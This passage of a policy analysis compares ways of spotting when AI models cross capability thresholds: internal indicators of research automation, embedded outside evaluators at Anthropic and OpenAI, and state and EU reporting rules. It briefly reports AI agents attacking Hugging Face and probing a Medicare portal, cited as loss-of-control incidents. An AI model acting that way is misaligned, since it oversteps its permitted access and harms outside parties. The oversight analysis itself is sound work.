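A developer could save money by using the two groups of tests for different purposes. Near tests need many tasks with measured human times, because they have to measure a model's ability precisely. Far tests only have to show that something unexpected has happened, so a handful of projects with rough time estimates, graded by hand, could be enough. A contest like the speedrun could be one of these projects, since other people have already done the human work.

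With so few far tests, the first warning might be a single success. Bova and colleagues say that early warnings are often dismissed as false positives when a deadline is close, and they list this among the barriers to good testing. A developer can guard against this by deciding beforehand what it will do after one success, such as repeating the task with new variants and holding the release until the results are in.

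## Continuous monitoring, outside access and reporting duties

A developer can sometimes notice that a model is more capable without a formal test. Its staff use the model every day, and it keeps records of what they ask for, what it costs and how often they have to step in. If someone checks these records every week, a sudden change can prompt a full test months before the next one is due. The records also cover unreleased models, which most outsiders can't test. However, they measure ability only indirectly, and they can change for many other reasons.

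### Indicators of AI research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far companies have automated AI research and how well people still oversee it. Developers already publish some such figures. OpenAI reports its agents' unaided success rate and what its researchers spend on them, and Anthropic reports the share of research work that Claude leads.

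| Indicator | How a company collects it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success without help | Sort agents' tasks by outcome and by whether a person stepped in | Staff may start handing over easier or harder tasks |
| Staff time | Software sorts on-screen activity into categories | It misses thinking away from the screen and the mental effort of checking AI work |
| Spending on agents | Price the computing that agents use | Prices change, and more use may not mean more useful work |
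| Share of work led by AI | Staff or AI models rate who led each piece of work | The result depends on what counts as a task and as leading it |
| AI's part in major decisions | Survey staff when they approve a training run or release | Staff may understate how much they relied on AI |
| Permissions | List the actions AI may take without human approval | Permissions also depend on how cautious the company is |

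The share of work led by AI is perhaps the easiest measure to misread. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The share also depends on what counts as a task. Suppose people at a company lead 100 tasks a month and an AI leads one. If the staff then give the AI 34 small jobs that nobody would have done before, its share rises from 1% to 26%, even though people still lead 100 tasks.

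Spending has a similar problem as an indicator. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking computing as a share of all research spending, because automation replaces wages with computing costs. If a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $4 billion on computing, the share is 80%. Doubling the computing budget for a larger training run raises it to 89%, even if what agents do hasn't changed. Counting only the computing that agents use avoids this error, but if the price of computing halves while agents' use doubles, spending stays the same and the indicator doesn't show the increase in use.

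Some indicators also change later than others. Test scores can rise as soon as a model improves, but the way staff spend their time changes only after they learn to use it, and headcount changes later still. Chan and colleagues point out that headcount may rise before full automation, because human work becomes more valuable while part of the job still requires people. A company waiting for its research staff to shrink would notice automation very late.

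They also propose tracking the share of AI-written code and analysis that turns out to have defects, and how long each defect took to find. The measured share will usually be too low for the most recent months, because some of their defects haven't been found yet.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several indicators together, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others. This works best when their errors are unrelated. But a price cut could increase the number of agent tasks, the share of work that AI leads and the time staff spend reviewing its output in the same month, even if models had not become more capable.

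Companies may not want to publish these figures, because they reveal strategy and weaknesses. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive ones only to auditors or government officials, or combining them into industry-wide totals. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, but these are among the slower or less direct indicators.

### Three levels of outside access

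Outsiders with access only to public models can't begin testing until release, and they may never see a model that a company keeps for internal use. But they can choose their own tests and publish whatever they find, which makes their work the easiest for others to check.

At the second level, a company gives outsiders limited access for a short time, usually just before a release. Some exercises are broader, such as the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. According to the publication list in METR's *Featured Research*, the report came out on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment ended, so its findings were at least two months old when readers first saw them.

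A short visit also limits how much evidence people can read. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they began with two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

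At the third level, an evaluator's staff work inside the company for months. They can follow a model through training and internal use, and ask the people who built it about odd results. They may also see problems that no prepared test would reveal. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

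METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic is the best public example of what this access can add, because it used the scores of unreleased models and a private risk report. Outsiders testing public models could not have seen either.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models and training. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

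Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic denied that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. By 8 October, according to one of the sources, Anthropic's position seemed to have changed.

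A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun working with employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the terms for three teams, using details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's publication terms come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

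| Team | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed limits on what they can examine | OpenAI can redact confidential information and must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
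| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected safety tests | No results on models used only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions |

OpenAI's fourth assessor, Goodfire, will mainly help the company's researchers by analyzing what happens inside models. METR will also work at OpenAI, where its first assessment covers one large reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

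OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the teams seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

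The assessments' focus makes them even less useful for recognizing capability milestones. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on safeguards and on alignment, meaning whether models follow their developers' intentions. It may reveal a dangerous tendency sooner, but checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is not the main task of any of the four teams. thezvi adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

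Anthropic's terms for METR are much closer to the promise, but they don't apply to every evaluator. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier.

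METR's November study came from an earlier arrangement. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said it began well before the new program and is separate from it. The study shows what METR can do with deep access, but it is not evidence of how the new terms work.

### Earlier knowledge, with conditions

An outside team may learn that a model has crossed a capability threshold months before the public does, but be unable to disclose it. Transluce can't publish results on a model that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found something alarming about such a model, recognition would come sooner only if the committee acted on the findings.

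Despite the redactions, METR published its main findings about Anthropic, though without much of the evidence behind them. In the spring pilot, by contrast, METR reported that companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report. Deeper access may therefore bring more redactions, but the difference may also reflect the studies' subjects, since how Anthropic speeds up its research is more valuable to competitors than most findings about misbehaving agents.

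SE Gyges argues that METR isn't independent, that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, who have legal backing.

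Outside evaluators need authority less to notice that a model has crossed a threshold than to make the company respond. METR had no power over Anthropic, yet it found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. But the public knows of this criticism because Anthropic's agreement allowed it to be made public, and a company with more to hide might have offered worse terms or no access.

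Staffing is a more immediate limit. METR has about 30 people, so placing six at each of five developers would take all of them. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also keep embedded evaluators from comparing companies and require more evaluators, who are already scarce.

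Larger firms have the staff but may have commercial ties. Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although Bot Mutiny reports that METR received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

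Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, employees who fear the same treatment may withhold useful information.

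### What the laws require

Laws can set a timetable that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show they comply. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Regular reporting | Reporting of serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A report at release, updated at least every six months for a company's most capable released models, with some exceptions | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware, depending on the harm |
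| California | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Similar to California's | 72 hours |

The EU rules are weakest for models used only internally. The AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market. Its explanatory text exempts models used purely for internal processes if the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company using an unreleased model to help build its next one could claim this exemption, though a regulator might argue that the work is essential to the company's products.

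The Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk" or the company learns that it will. The law presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Frontier models pass this level long before the end of training, so the notice doesn't show which abilities they have gained.

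California's law directly covers internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from that use, and send the regular summaries to the state's emergency services office. The law sets a schedule for the summaries but not for the assessments behind them, so a company that assesses its internal models twice a year could file on time with results almost six months old. The summaries are also exempt from California's public-records law, so officials may learn of a problem that the public doesn't know about.

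A duty to have a framework does not guarantee that it contains firm limits. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who claims that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could help establish whether companies do what they promise, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can enforce only what the framework contains.

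None of the incident deadlines starts just because a model crosses a capability threshold. They generally require harm, a security breach or a serious loss of control, and they run from when the company discovers or becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI took at least 32 days to discover that its agents had probed a Medicare portal, and neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline would have shortened that wait. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". How many of these a company must report depends on how the law defines an incident.

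### The same crossing on three schedules

Suppose an unreleased model crosses a threshold on an unknown date, and its time horizon keeps doubling every four months. A test that takes one month to run and check always detects the crossing. Under an annual audit, the auditor needs two more months to collect other evidence and write a report. Under a quarterly schedule, the company runs the test every three months and reports each result immediately.

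Suppose that, for continuous monitoring, the company calculates an indicator each week that rises in step with the time horizon. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of one doubling, so the company averages the last eight. Because the average includes older readings, it lags by three and a half weeks. The wait for the next reading adds half a week, so the average typically reaches the threshold four weeks after the model does. The company then runs the one-month test.

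| Schedule | Average delay | Longest delay | Growth in time horizon during the average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | 9 months | 15 months | 4.8 times |
| Quarterly test and report | 2.5 months | 4 months | 1.5 times |
| Weekly indicator that triggers a test | about 1.9 months | no fixed limit | 1.4 times |
| Weekly indicator used as proof | about 3.7 months | no fixed limit | 1.9 times |

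In the last row, the company skips the test and waits until the average is two standard errors above the threshold. The standard error of an average of eight readings is 1/√8, or 0.35 doublings, so the model has to gain another 0.7 doublings, which takes 2.8 months. The indicator beats quarterly testing only if the company treats it as a reason to test. Some of these tests will come too early because a few readings are high by chance, and the company will have to repeat those tests.

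The result also depends on knowing which reading corresponds to the threshold. If the company sets the alarm one doubling too high, the delay grows by four months, to almost six. If it also kept the quarterly tests, the longest delay would still be four months.

A less reliable test makes frequent testing less valuable. With a sensitivity of 2 in Bova and colleagues' model, missed detections add two months on average, raising the delay to 11 months for the annual audit and 4.5 months for the quarterly test. The annual audit is still the slowest by far, although an auditor with access to old records may be able to work out when the crossing happened.

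The delays in the table end when the company learns of a crossing. If the company discovers one through the weekly indicator but tells officials only in its next quarterly filing, they wait another month and a half on average, for a total delay of about 3.4 months. That is longer than under the quarterly schedule, where the company reports each test as soon as the test finishes. Officials would benefit from continuous monitoring only if the company reported a crossing when it found one.
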